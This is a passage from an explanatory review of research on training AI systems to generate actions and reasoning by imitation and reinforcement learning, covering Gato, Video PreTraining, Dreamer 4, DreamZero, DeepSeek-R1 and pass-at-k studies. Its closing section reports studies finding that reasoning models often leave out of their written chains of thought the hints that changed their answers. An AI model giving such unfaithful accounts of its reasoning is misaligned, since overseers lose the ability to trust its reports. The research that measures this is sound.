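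If Levine is right, the success of language models is a poorer precedent for other kinds of data than premise 3 assumes. Text contains many thoughts, but people rarely describe movements in useful detail, so this success is much better evidence about generating thoughts than about generating movements. Levine is still optimistic about robots because they have a job to do. He asked Patel to imagine watching recordings of sport for a year and only then learning that he would have to play tennis. Someone who knew about the tennis from the start would learn far more from the same recordings. Levine expects a model that learns to control a robot to have the same advantage when it watches video, because its task determines which parts of the picture matter.

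## Systems trained to generate actions

Since 2022, researchers have built several systems that do the kind of task Levine has in mind, such as stacking blocks, finding diamonds in a video game or clearing a table. All learned partly by imitating recordings. They differ in who made the recordings, what the engineers added to imitation, and how well they handled tasks missing from the data.

### Gato: one network for 604 tasks

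DeepMind's Gato is the most direct test of whether the recipe for generative models transfers to actions, because its designers treated actions as one more kind of text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna et al., 2022) describes a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer that played Atari games, captioned photographs, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm, all with the same weights. DeepMind trained it on 604 tasks at once. About 85% of the training data came from control tasks, and the rest was text and captioned images.

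To fit such different data into one sequence, the researchers converted each kind as follows:

- Text became word pieces numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Button presses became whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint torques and other continuous values, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, fell into 1,024 equal steps numbered from 32,000 upwards. A torque of 0.5 became token 32,768.
- Images became squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and a small network turned each square into a list of numbers that took the place of a token.

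Button presses have the same numbers as some word pieces, so the network has to use context to distinguish the two in its input and output.

Gato's training loss counted only text and actions. The network received images and sensor readings as input but did not have to predict them, so it was trained as a policy and not as a world model. Gato therefore tests whether the training method for language models works on actions, but it provides no evidence about image generators.

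Gato learned simulated control tasks by copying specialist agents rather than people. Those agents had learned the tasks through reinforcement learning, and the researchers kept only episodes that scored at least 80% of the score the specialist could sustain. Nobody has a similar stock of high-scoring recordings for most human work.

Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random behaviour and 100% is the specialist's performance. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games. A network of the same size trained on Atari alone beat the average human at 44, so broader training seems to have lowered Atari performance at this size, as Aghajanyan and colleagues' formula for mixed data would suggest.

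Reed and colleagues also compared models with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters. After the same amount of training, the larger models did clearly better on average across the tasks they had trained on. Three sizes are too few to establish a scaling law. The researchers didn't train a larger model because it would have been too slow to control a robot in real time.

### Whether Gato did more than mimic

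Reed and colleagues hoped that Gato would learn a new task from a recorded demonstration, as GPT-3 did from written examples, but early tests in new environments showed no significant benefit. One likely reason is that Gato could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image can take up more than a hundred, so most of a demonstration didn't fit. On familiar tasks, the demonstration mainly identified the task. It also reduced the delusions that Ortega and colleagues described, in which a model treats its own guess as evidence.

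The researchers therefore gave the network further training on a few demonstrations of each new task. They held out four tasks, pretrained the 364-million-parameter model on different selections of data, and compared the results:

- For swinging up a pole on a cart and for a simulated assembly job, pretraining on everything worked best, and pretraining on similar control tasks came second. Pretraining on images and text alone gave no benefit with the pole and made the assembly results worse.
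- For collecting apples in a 3D world, pretraining on images and text did help. Data from the same 3D world was already enough to get close to the maximum score.
- For Atari boxing, starting from random weights seemed to work better than any pretraining.

The first two tasks involved no images, while the apple task used fairly natural-looking ones. The controlled experiments on transfer showed the same pattern.

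The strongest sign of transfer came from a test on a real robot. All the stacking data in Gato's pretraining showed a red block being placed on a blue one. The researchers collected 500 demonstrations of putting a blue block on a green one, which took under three hours. After further training, Gato succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts. But Gato had seen some 15,000 real episodes of stacking, and its further training included simulated demonstrations of the new task. Most of the gain could have come from practice at stacking rather than from Atari or conversation.

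Reed and colleagues concluded that "scaling up and iterating on this same basic approach" can produce a useful general-purpose agent. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) also expected unified models to improve, but judged that Gato "does not fully benefit from a shared framework". Gato's results fit this more sceptical view better. It held several hundred skills in one set of weights, which was new, but learning one skill helped mainly with similar ones. Whether a much larger Gato would have generalised further is still unknown, because the field largely moved on to a different design.

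*Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still describes Gato as the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. It says that researchers began building on pretrained multimodal models, as Google DeepMind did with RT-2, because training general policies from scratch takes so much computation. *From Multimodal LLMs to Generalist Embodied Agents* (2024) describes an agent built this way, which handles robot arms, navigation, games and computer interfaces. In a simulated home, it picked up objects in 83% of trials in unseen scenes, better than a policy trained by reinforcement learning with access to the simulator's exact state. Its developers still found that after the supervised stage of training, the agent lacked varied data and was rarely robust to mistakes, a weakness predicted by the theory of behaviour cloning.

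### Key presses inferred from video

Gato needed recordings with the actions included. Most video of people doing things lacks them, and Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, found a way to fill them in. They worked at OpenAI and chose the building game Minecraft, because players had posted an enormous amount of footage online. Their method had three steps:

1. They paid people to play while a program recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse, which gave them about 2,000 hours of labelled play.
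2. They used these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that looks at a stretch of video and infers what the player pressed.
3. They ran this network over about 70,000 hours of online video and trained a policy on the inferred actions by behaviour cloning.

Inferring an action is much easier than choosing one, because the network's input includes what happened next. If a block breaks, the player must have been hitting it, and the network can infer this without modelling the player's reasons. The inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right on held-out recordings, and it needed about a hundredth as much data as a policy trained on the same recordings. Later tests suggested that 100 hours of labelled play, costing about $2,000, would have been nearly as good.

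The researchers set their agents the goal of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. To make one, a player has to chop wood, build a crafting table, make wooden and then stone tools, find iron, smelt it in a furnace and dig deep for diamonds. Skilled players often take more than 20 minutes, or 24,000 actions. The table shows how far agents got with each kind of training. The first two agents in the table had no particular goal and played for an hour.

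| Training | Result |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning on online video | A crafting table about once in five hours of play; the paid players made more than five an hour |
| The same, then cloning of people building a simple house | Wooden and stone tools |
| Reinforcement learning from random weights | Almost no reward, and no reliable way of collecting wood |
| Behaviour cloning on online video, then reinforcement learning | Iron ore and furnaces, but no smelted iron |
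| The same, with extra cloning of early-game video in between | A diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of games |

Reinforcement learning alone failed because the first reward was almost unreachable. Chopping a log takes 60 consecutive presses of the attack button. An agent that pressed it at random half the time would do this about once in 10¹⁸ attempts, so it would have no rewards to learn from. The agent trained by imitation already chopped trees, so reinforcement learning had a behavior to strengthen.

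The best agent made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of games and collected diamonds in almost 20%, compared with 57% and 15% for people given the same goal. But people made a diamond pickaxe in 12% of games, so most of those who found diamonds went on to make one, while the agent did so only about one time in eight. The agent had also practised for the equivalent of 22 years of continuous play, with a reward for each item on the way to the pickaxe. Engineers had written the list of items, so the agent didn't have to work out the plan.

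While the agent practised, the researchers also penalised it for moving too far from the behaviour it had learned by imitation. Without this penalty, it never got past the first few items. It lost skills it would have needed later while learning to chop trees better, because it had not yet been rewarded for using them.

Video PreTraining strongly supports the third reading of the argument, in which imitation gives reinforcement learning a usable start. It gives less support for judging progress by prediction loss. The policy's loss on the paid players' recordings began to rise after seven passes through the video data, but its play didn't get worse, and later versions responded better to further training. Baker and colleagues complained that the lack of a consistent link between loss and performance had slowed them down. Pearce and colleagues found strong correlations between the two, but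 in simpler games.

The policy was general only within Minecraft, and even there nobody could simply tell it what to do. Adding captions from online videos as an input let the researchers steer it, but only weakly.

Reinforcement learning can also find diamonds in Minecraft without human recordings, under easier conditions. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced Dreamer 3, an agent that learns a world model from its own play and practises inside it. Every Dreamer 3 agent trained on Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, about 1,400 hours of play. But it could craft an item with a single command and received a list of what it was carrying, while OpenAI's agent had to drag items around the screen with a mouse. Imitation was therefore essential for the learning method and harder interface that OpenAI used, but not necessarily for the task itself.

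### Practice inside a learned game

Dreamer 4, the successor to Dreamer 3, comes closest to using both factors of a trajectory as the argument from faces suggests. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, built it at Google DeepMind without letting it play Minecraft during training. They used 2,541 hours of OpenAI's paid recordings and trained a 2-billion-parameter network in three stages:

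1. The network learned to generate the next video frame, given the earlier frames and the player's actions. It removes noise from a compressed version of each frame, as image generators do.
2. It learned to predict the players' actions and whether they had completed each of 20 small tasks, such as mining iron ore.
3. It practised by reinforcement learning on video that it generated itself, with its own predictions of success as the reward.

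A learned game is useful for practice only if it responds correctly to the player. To test this, a person attempted 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4's generated video, such as building a wall or riding a boat, and completed 14. In a rival world model, Oasis, the person completed five, partly because large structures that nobody had built kept appearing after the person placed a few blocks. But Dreamer 4 remembered less than ten seconds of play, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed incorrectly.

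They also guarded against a form of causal confusion. The part of the network that predicts video receives the agent's actions but not its current task. Otherwise it might learn that players told to mine diamonds tend to find them, and generate diamonds even if the agent had done nothing to obtain them.

The researchers then tested each agent in 1,000 hour-long games. The table gives the percentage of games in which it obtained each item.

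| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video PreTraining, cloning only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning from random weights | 53.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning from Gemma 3, a vision-language model | 76.7 | 11.2 | 0 |
| Behaviour cloning from the video world model | 89.4 | 16.9 | 0 |
| The same, with practice in generated video | 90.1 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The second, third and fourth rows show what learning to predict video contributes. Starting from the world model instead of random weights raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 0.6% to 16.9%. It also worked better than starting from Gemma 3, which had trained on far more data. This is some of the best evidence that a network can learn something useful for action by generating images. The comparison with random weights isn't quite even, because the world model had trained on all the recordings, while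 the other agent saw only the parts relevant to its tasks. The video was also all of Minecraft, and Hafner and colleagues left pretraining on general internet video for later work.

Practice in generated video nearly doubled the success rate for the iron pickaxe and produced the only diamonds, though in only seven of 1,000 games. After years of practice in the real game, OpenAI's best agent found diamonds in almost 20% of its games, which were a sixth as long. Practising in generated video works, but in these results it was a weak substitute for practising in the real game.

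Much of the planning again came from the engineers. During the test, a program gave the agent 25 instructions in a fixed order, from logs to diamonds, moving to the next whenever the agent finished one. A version of the fourth agent without task instructions made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of games, so the instructions mattered at least as much as the world model. Dreamer 4 learned many connected skills from recordings, but the test didn't show whether it could work out for itself which skills a distant goal requires.

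Hafner and colleagues say that Dreamer 4 did better than OpenAI's older agent with 100 times less data. That figure counts all 270,000 hours of video OpenAI collected, but OpenAI trained on about 70,000 hours after filtering, so the ratio is closer to 28. They also compared Dreamer 4 with a version of the older agent that had further training on early-game video, rather than the version trained on house-building, which did make stone tools.

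In a separate experiment, they trained the world model on all the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of it. This gave 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from supplying all the actions, on two measures of how closely the generated frames matched real ones. When they supplied actions only from the game's ordinary landscape, the model also responded fairly well to actions in two strange regions that it had seen only in unlabelled video. So a world model can learn most of what it needs from unlabelled video and learn how the controls work from few labels. But this experiment measured only the quality of the generated video. The agent that found diamonds learned from all 2,541 hours of labelled play, and nobody has shown that it could have done so with 100.

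### Robots that follow their own predicted video

In their 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues also suggested that video generators could serve as planners, agents and simulators in the physical world, much as language models do for tasks in text. A robot might generate a video of itself doing a job and then work out which movements would reproduce what the video shows.

By 2026, researchers had a name for policies of this kind, world action models. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, present one called DreamZero, built by NVIDIA from Wan2.1, an existing video generator with 14 billion parameters. DreamZero generates the next 1.6 seconds of video and the matching robot movements together. Leaving out the robot's readings of its own joints, the probability it learns is:

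p(video, actions | past, instruction) = p(video | past, instruction) × p(actions | past, video)

The last factor is an inverse dynamics model like OpenAI's, except that its input is a predicted future rather than a recorded one. Usually, a policy picks an action and a world model predicts the result. DreamZero instead starts with a predicted result and infers the action. The generator's original training had already taught it a lot about how scenes change, so the designers expected it to need robot data mainly to learn the second factor.

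After each movement, the program replaces the predicted frames with the cameras' actual images. Ye and colleagues say this eliminates compounding errors. It does stop mistakes in one generated frame from causing mistakes in the next, but a robot that has knocked over a cup still has to deal with a situation its demonstrators may never have encountered.

The researchers recorded about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot in homes, shops, offices and restaurants, favoring variety over repetition. They trained DreamZero on this data and compared it with two vision-language-action models, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and NVIDIA's own GR00T N1.6. Models of this kind, which began with RT-2, are built on a model of images and text. Both had trained on thousands of hours of other robot data before training on the same recordings. A separate comparison used a one-armed robot and a public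 dataset. Every trial took place in an unfamiliar setting, and the two-armed tests also used new objects.

| Test (NVIDIA's own trials) | DreamZero | Best vision-language-action model |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, familiar tasks, average progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two arms, unseen tasks, average progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One arm, unseen tasks, average progress | 49% | 33% |
| One arm, unseen tasks, completed | 22.5% | 12.5% |

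The unseen tasks included ironing, untying shoelaces and taking a hat off a mannequin. An unseen task could also be fairly similar to a familiar one. For example, folding socks counted as unseen even if the training data showed people folding shirts.

"Progress" gives partial credit, so it makes the results look better than a customer would find them. With one arm, DreamZero completed nine of 40 attempts at unseen tasks, and its rivals completed five and three. Partial credit also raised the rivals' scores, because they often reached for an object and tried to grasp it regardless of the instruction. DreamZero's lead in completed tasks rests on a handful of trials. NVIDIA both built DreamZero and ran the trials, though it did publish a result in which one of its own products lost.

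The researchers also trained the rival designs from their image-and-text weights without any earlier robot data, which allows a more direct comparison of weight transfer. On the same 500 hours, these models made almost no progress, even on easy jobs such as picking up fruit. The video generator's weights therefore seem to help a robot in a way that weights trained to answer questions about still images do not, presumably because they contain knowledge of how things move.

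That conclusion needs two qualifications. First, DreamZero also kept learning to predict video from the robot recordings, so every frame gave it a training signal, while the other models learned only from the actions. Ye and colleagues' ablations don't include a DreamZero trained from random weights, which would show how much of the gain came from web video. Second, a score of zero on an easy task could mean that the other models' training settings suited repetitive demonstrations and nobody had adapted them to varied ones.

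In a smaller test, a 14-billion-parameter DreamZero averaged 50% progress on easy tasks, and a 5-billion-parameter one averaged 21%. The smaller model more often generated impossible scenes, which the robot then tried to act out. Most failures of the full system had the same cause. If this holds up, a more accurate video generator would directly improve the robot. Making the video look more realistic may not be enough, because Motamed and colleagues found that realistic-looking video doesn't guarantee accurate physics.

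Ye and colleagues also tried to teach DreamZero new tasks by showing it video without any actions. They added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the unseen tasks to further training, and average progress on those tasks rose from 38% to 54%. Using 20 minutes of video from a different robot instead raised it to 55%. If the effect is real, the enormous supply of video of people using their hands could replace much of the robot data. But the averages have standard errors of 8 to 10 points, so if the trials were independent, each gain is less than one and a half times its own standard error. The extra training might also have improved performance without the new video.

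Adapting the model to a new robot took 30 minutes of recordings covering 11 tasks. The new robot could then follow instructions to pick up and place objects that weren't in those recordings, such as a teddy bear and a pumpkin. This was an easy case because both robots have two arms with simple grippers. A robot hand with many joints would probably need more data, because more possible movements could produce any given video.

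DreamZero mostly lost its advantage on familiar tasks. After training on an extra 33 hours of shirt-folding recordings and 40 hours of table-clearing, it did about as well as the better rival on both, though it was clearly better at packing fruit. A video generator's weights therefore seem to help most when a robot has little relevant experience, which is when generality matters. DreamZero's memory also covers only about six seconds, and it struggles with tasks that need precision finer than a centimetre, such as inserting a key. It needs two expensive processors to update its plan seven times a second.

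*Cosmos Policy* (2026) provides some support from a separate system, also built by training a video model further on robot data. With 50 demonstrations per task, it succeeded 67.1% of the time on a benchmark where an earlier video-based policy had needed 300 per task to reach 66.0%. It can also plan by predicting the results of its actions. Its predictions became more accurate and its planning more effective after it trained on recordings of its own attempts. Demonstrations alone had taught it little about what happens when things go wrong, a gap that DAgger was designed to fill.

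### Recordings of games and computer screens

Researchers have since extended OpenAI's method of inferring actions beyond one game. In *NitroGen*, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) automatically extracted players' actions from 40,000 hours of public video covering more than 1,000 games, and trained a single policy by behaviour cloning. They report that it fights in 3D action games, makes precise jumps in 2D games and explores procedurally generated worlds. The dataset averages about 40 hours per game, compared with the 70,000 hours of Minecraft that OpenAI used, so NitroGen tests whether skill at one game helps with another. Google DeepMind has also pursued a single agent for many virtual worlds, most recently in *SIMA 2* (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025).

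Ordinary computer work is a more valuable target, because so many jobs consist of it. The company Standard Intelligence says it has collected 11 million hours of screen recordings and used an inverse dynamics model to label the part on which it trained FDM-1, a model that operates a computer. In *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company claims that FDM-1 can explore complex websites, carry out a series of steps in design software and drive a real car, and that it improves consistently with scale. It also says the model can take in almost two hours of video as a million tokens, or roughly five tokens per frame. Gato could take in only 1,024 tokens, which sometimes covered only a few moments of a task.

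Eleven million hours is about 1,250 years, some 22 times the largest robot dataset described earlier and one-eightieth of Goldberg's figure for images and text. Standard Intelligence's *A Brief Fundraising Update* says that, because of FDM-1, progress in computer use is now limited by computation rather than data. All of this comes from a company announcing a product and raising money, but the claim about data is plausible because screen recordings are plentiful and labelling them is becoming routine. For example, p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* describes a labelling model that anyone can download. Adapted from an existing vision-language model, it takes ten screenshots covering about two seconds and lists the key presses, clicks and scrolling they imply.

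Labels like these have limits that more video won't remove. A keyboard shortcut that copies text may leave no trace on the screen, so no model can reliably recover it. The recordings also don't show what a worker read on paper, heard in a meeting or was trying to achieve. A model that imitates an accountant's clicks could learn to enter figures confidently with no way to check whether they are right, which is the problem of the hidden prize on a larger scale. Standard Intelligence says its new funding is for models that "explore and learn like humans do", so it too seems to expect that recordings alone won't be enough.

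## Systems trained to generate reasoning

Thoughts are harder to collect than actions, because people mostly publish only their conclusions. To see what is missing, let x be a question, z a written chain of thought and y an answer. A model that reasons before it answers gives y with probability

p(y | x) = Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible chain of thought z. Libraries are full of questions and answers, but a system that learns by imitation also needs examples of z. Reinforcement learning can do without them if someone supplies the questions and a way to check the answers.

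OpenAI could recover missing key presses from Minecraft footage because most of them changed the screen, but an idea that a mathematician tried and dropped can't be recovered from the finished proof. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, similarly reports that answers written by people often omit the steps in which the writer reflects on an approach or checks a result, so they aren't always the best examples to learn from.

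### Chain of thought and model size

Language models had absorbed some reasoning from ordinary text. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) brought it out without changing the model's weights, by putting just eight arithmetic problems with worked solutions before each new question. One question asked how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model replied 27 when the examples gave only answers. When they included worked solutions, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

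Chains of thought helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than when they answered directly. In the largest models, chains of thought more than doubled scores on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems.

The researchers also tested why the steps helped. They had the model write a row of dots instead of reasoning, which gave it the same chance to do extra computation, but it scored about the same as it did without any steps. Writing the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. So the content of the steps seems to have mattered, and the model had to write them before the answer. The researchers also read 50 chains of reasoning that had led one model to a correct answer, and found that 48 were sound and two had reached it by luck.

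The threshold of 100 billion parameters no longer holds. DeepSeek has since trained much smaller models, including one with 7 billion parameters, to reason well by having them imitate a larger model's chains of thought. The threshold probably had as much to do with the training data of the time as with model size.

### An agent that imitates thoughts

In *Thought Cloning*, Hu and Clune (2023) trained an agent on thoughts and actions together. This is the most literal test of the claim that a network can learn to generate both. The agent moved through BabyAI, a simulated maze of nine rooms containing coloured keys, balls, boxes and doors. It received a mission in words, such as picking up one object and then putting another beside a third, and saw only the 7-by-7 patch of squares in front of it.

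The thoughts in the data were synthetic. BabyAI comes with a hand-written program that can solve any of its mazes, and Hu and Clune translated the program's internal state into sentences such as "open red door to explore". This gave them a million trajectories with a thought for every step. They occasionally inserted a random thought and a few random actions to imitate the noise in real recordings.

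One part of the network wrote a thought, and another chose an action after reading it. Training minimised the sum, over all steps, of

−2 log p(thought | mission, observations, earlier thoughts) − log p(action | mission, observations, thought)

The second term is ordinary behaviour cloning with the thought as an extra input, and the first penalises thoughts that differ from the program's.

The agent learned much faster than one trained by behaviour cloning alone and finished with a higher success rate. A network of almost the same design, trained without the sentences, also did substantially worse, so the extra parameters don't explain the gain. The advantage grew in mazes that needed longer solutions or had more complicated missions than those in training. When the researchers replaced the agent's thoughts with the program's, it succeeded almost every time, even in the hardest mazes, so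 its weakness was in deciding what to do rather than in carrying it out.

An early version did well in training, but in tests it often switched back and forth between wrong plans. During training, the action network had received only the program's perfect thoughts, so it had never practised acting on a mistaken one. The imitation driver has the same problem when it drifts out of its lane. Hu and Clune fixed it by gradually replacing the program's thoughts with the agent's own as training went on.

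They expect the method to do best on internet videos of people talking while they play or work, and estimate that millions of hours of such video exist. Some of this commentary is irrelevant to the task, such as requests to subscribe. A harder problem is that people explaining a game mention what seems interesting and leave out what has become automatic, whereas the solver's sentences described exactly what determined its next move. The experiment shows that imitating thoughts helps when the record of them is complete and accurate, but no large collection of human thinking meets that condition.

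### When copying works

Another model can generate as many of the missing chains of thought as engineers want, but early attempts to copy stronger models were disappointing. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) studied open-source language models trained to imitate stronger ones such as ChatGPT. The copies picked up the style and followed instructions better, but remained much weaker at facts, programming and problem solving. Crowd workers who compared the answers had trouble seeing the difference. This illustrates the weakness of the direct approach, which infers competence from output that looks right.

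Two years later, imitation gave a very different result in *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 32-billion-parameter model on just 1,000 questions with written reasoning, chosen for difficulty, variety and quality. The model beat o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, by up to 27% on competition mathematics.

They also found a crude way to make the model think for longer. When it was about to stop, the program added the word "Wait" and made it continue, which often led it to correct a mistake. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong school students, this raised its score from 50% to 57%, or about two more of the 30 problems.

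A thousand examples can't have taught the model mathematics. At 5,000 tokens each, they would total 5 million, about a three-millionth of the text DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) concludes that the ability to reason was latent in the pretrained weights. That would also explain much of the difference between the two results, because the earlier copies started from weaker models and imitation couldn't bring out knowledge they didn't have. The training material probably mattered too, since a reasoning trace shows how a strong model reached its conclusion, which a finished answer leaves out.

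### How DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek went further and left out the examples of reasoning. It started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model with 671 billion parameters that had learned to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books. It then trained the model by reinforcement learning alone, repeating these steps:

1. The program gives the model a question in mathematics, programming or logic, and asks it to write its reasoning before its answer.
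2. The model writes 16 separate attempts, each up to 32,768 tokens long at first and twice that later.
3. A program checks each attempt. It compares a mathematical answer with the known one, or runs the code on a set of tests. The reward depends on whether the result is right and the format correct, and ignores the quality of the reasoning.
4. The program scores each attempt against the others in its group: (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.
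5. Training makes attempts with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely, while limiting how far the model can move in one step.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each right answer gets a reward of 1, and the format is always correct. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so a right attempt scores +1.7 and a wrong one −0.6. Training then strengthens everything in the four successful chains, including any steps that contributed nothing. If all 16 attempts fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing about how to solve that question.

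DeepSeek trained the model for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. With a majority vote over several attempts, it reached 86.7%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative methods, though nobody had shown it how during this training.

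DeepSeek says the web data used to train R1-Zero's base model contained a lot of mathematics and code. The base model had therefore trained on many examples of reasoning, and could already produce plausible attempts for reinforcement learning to select from. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have indirectly imitated a few of those models, although it was meant to learn without them.

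R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the company first collected thousands of examples of more readable reasoning. After training to imitate them, the model scored 59.0% on the AIME, and a round of reinforcement learning raised this to 74.0%. Imitation can evidently achieve much of this performance when good reasoning traces exist.

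### Whether rewards add ability or bring it out

In Patel's debate, the Skeptic said nobody had shown that reinforcement learning adds to a language model's abilities rather than bringing out existing ones. R1-Zero's scores don't show this either, because a model that could solve a problem once in a hundred attempts, and now solves it nearly every time, has become far more useful but may not have learned anything new.

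Researchers try to separate the two possibilities with pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. They usually draw a larger number of attempts, n, and count the correct ones, c:

pass-at-k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If 2 of 10 attempts are right, then 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no right answer, so pass-at-3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%.

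A model can improve on single attempts and get worse on many. Imagine a test of two problems:

| Model | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Average pass-at-1 | Average pass-at-256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern in real models. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The reinforcement-trained models did better when each model had one or a few attempts at a problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the original models caught up and usually overtook them. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter model on 821 mathematics problems that it didn't train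 on.

| Training steps | Pass-at-1 | Pass-at-256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the AIME, one base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a set of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model never did, but failed to solve four that the starting model had solved.

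With hundreds of attempts, some right answers will be lucky guesses. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the successful chains of thought for the hardest school problems that the base model had solved, and found at least one valid chain for 24 of the 25 problems. Results were similar in programming, where guessing is nearly impossible because code has to pass every test. The researchers conclude that the reasoning the trained models use is already present in the base models. Training a model to imitate a stronger model's chains of thought, however, raised the success rate at every number of attempts, so it seemed to add something new.

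This result supports premise 3, although it looks unfavorable to reinforcement learning. If Yue and colleagues are right, a model trained only to predict text can already generate sound chains of thought for most of these problems, but it doesn't do so often. Making use of one good chain among 256 requires a reliable checker, so the rise from 10% to 28% on a single attempt matters a lot in practice.

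The experiment is a limited test of what longer training can do. The 2025 paper ProRL argued that prolonged reinforcement learning does extend a model's abilities. The run in the table generated about 460,000 attempts, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. It went through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times, while R1-Zero went through its questions less than twice. Some of the narrowing could come from repeating too few problems too many times, although Yue and colleagues saw the same crossing in models that other groups had trained on other data.

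### Problems just beyond a model's reach

Researchers can't tell what a commercial model learned from trillions of tokens of web text. Zhang, Neubig and Yue avoided this uncertainty in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) by training tiny models from scratch on artificial word problems. They pretrained the models on problems with 2 to 10 arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning at different levels of difficulty. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was also correct.

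On problems of the familiar length, training improved single attempts but not pass-at-128, as the sceptics would predict. But training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could solve occasionally, raised pass-at-128 on those problems and on longer ones by up to 42 percentage points. Problems with 17 to 20 operations were too hard to train on because the model almost never earned a reward.

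The pretraining data also had to include some simple problems in the new setting (a school instead of a zoo, for instance). Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the skill when these problems made up none or only 0.1% of the data, but succeeded at 1%. Zhang and colleagues think this explains the dispute, since ordinary mathematics and programming are already common in pretraining data, leaving little room for new ability to appear.

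Work from 2026 mostly supports this account. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can build new abilities by improving simpler tasks that the model can already solve. For example, if a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each right 60% of the time, it will complete all of them about once in 27,000 attempts, so it would almost certainly fail a test that allows 256. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. The model has only become more reliable at things it could already do, but it can now solve a problem that was practically out of reach. Whether training counts as adding an ability or bringing out an existing one therefore depends partly on how many attempts the tester allows.

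*Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems together and trained models on the pairs. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% when trained on the separate problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%. These are average scores, so they don't show whether the base models could have found the answers with many attempts. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Trained models could handle more numbers than they had seen in training, and new arrangements of the calculation, but some arrangements remained difficult even when they needed no more steps than others.

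Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, found that small models that reliably performed each individual operation could still fail to learn to combine them, because they never happened to produce a complete solution that could earn a reward. After the models were given a modest number of worked combinations, reinforcement learning brought large gains. OpenAI's Minecraft agent had the same difficulty collecting its first log. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also identifies the missing reward on unsolved problems as the main obstacle, and proposes arranging the problems in a suitable order.

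The gradual training that Patel's Believer proposed is more plausible given these experiments, at least where each stage is close enough to the one before. Most of the experiments used artificial tasks and models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so they don't show how many stages a large model could complete.

### Whether the written thoughts produce the answer

A model can be rewarded for a right answer even if the reasoning it wrote beforehand isn't how it reached that answer. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects the process that produced the model's answer.

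To test whether models report what influences their answers, Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, added cues to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a cue had changed the answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the cue's influence in 59% of those cases, and DeepSeek's ordinary language model did so in 7%. Training to reason seems to have helped a lot, but R1 still gave an incomplete account in about two cases out of five.

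The figure also depends heavily on the kind of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. A single percentage is therefore a poor measure of how faithful a model is in general.

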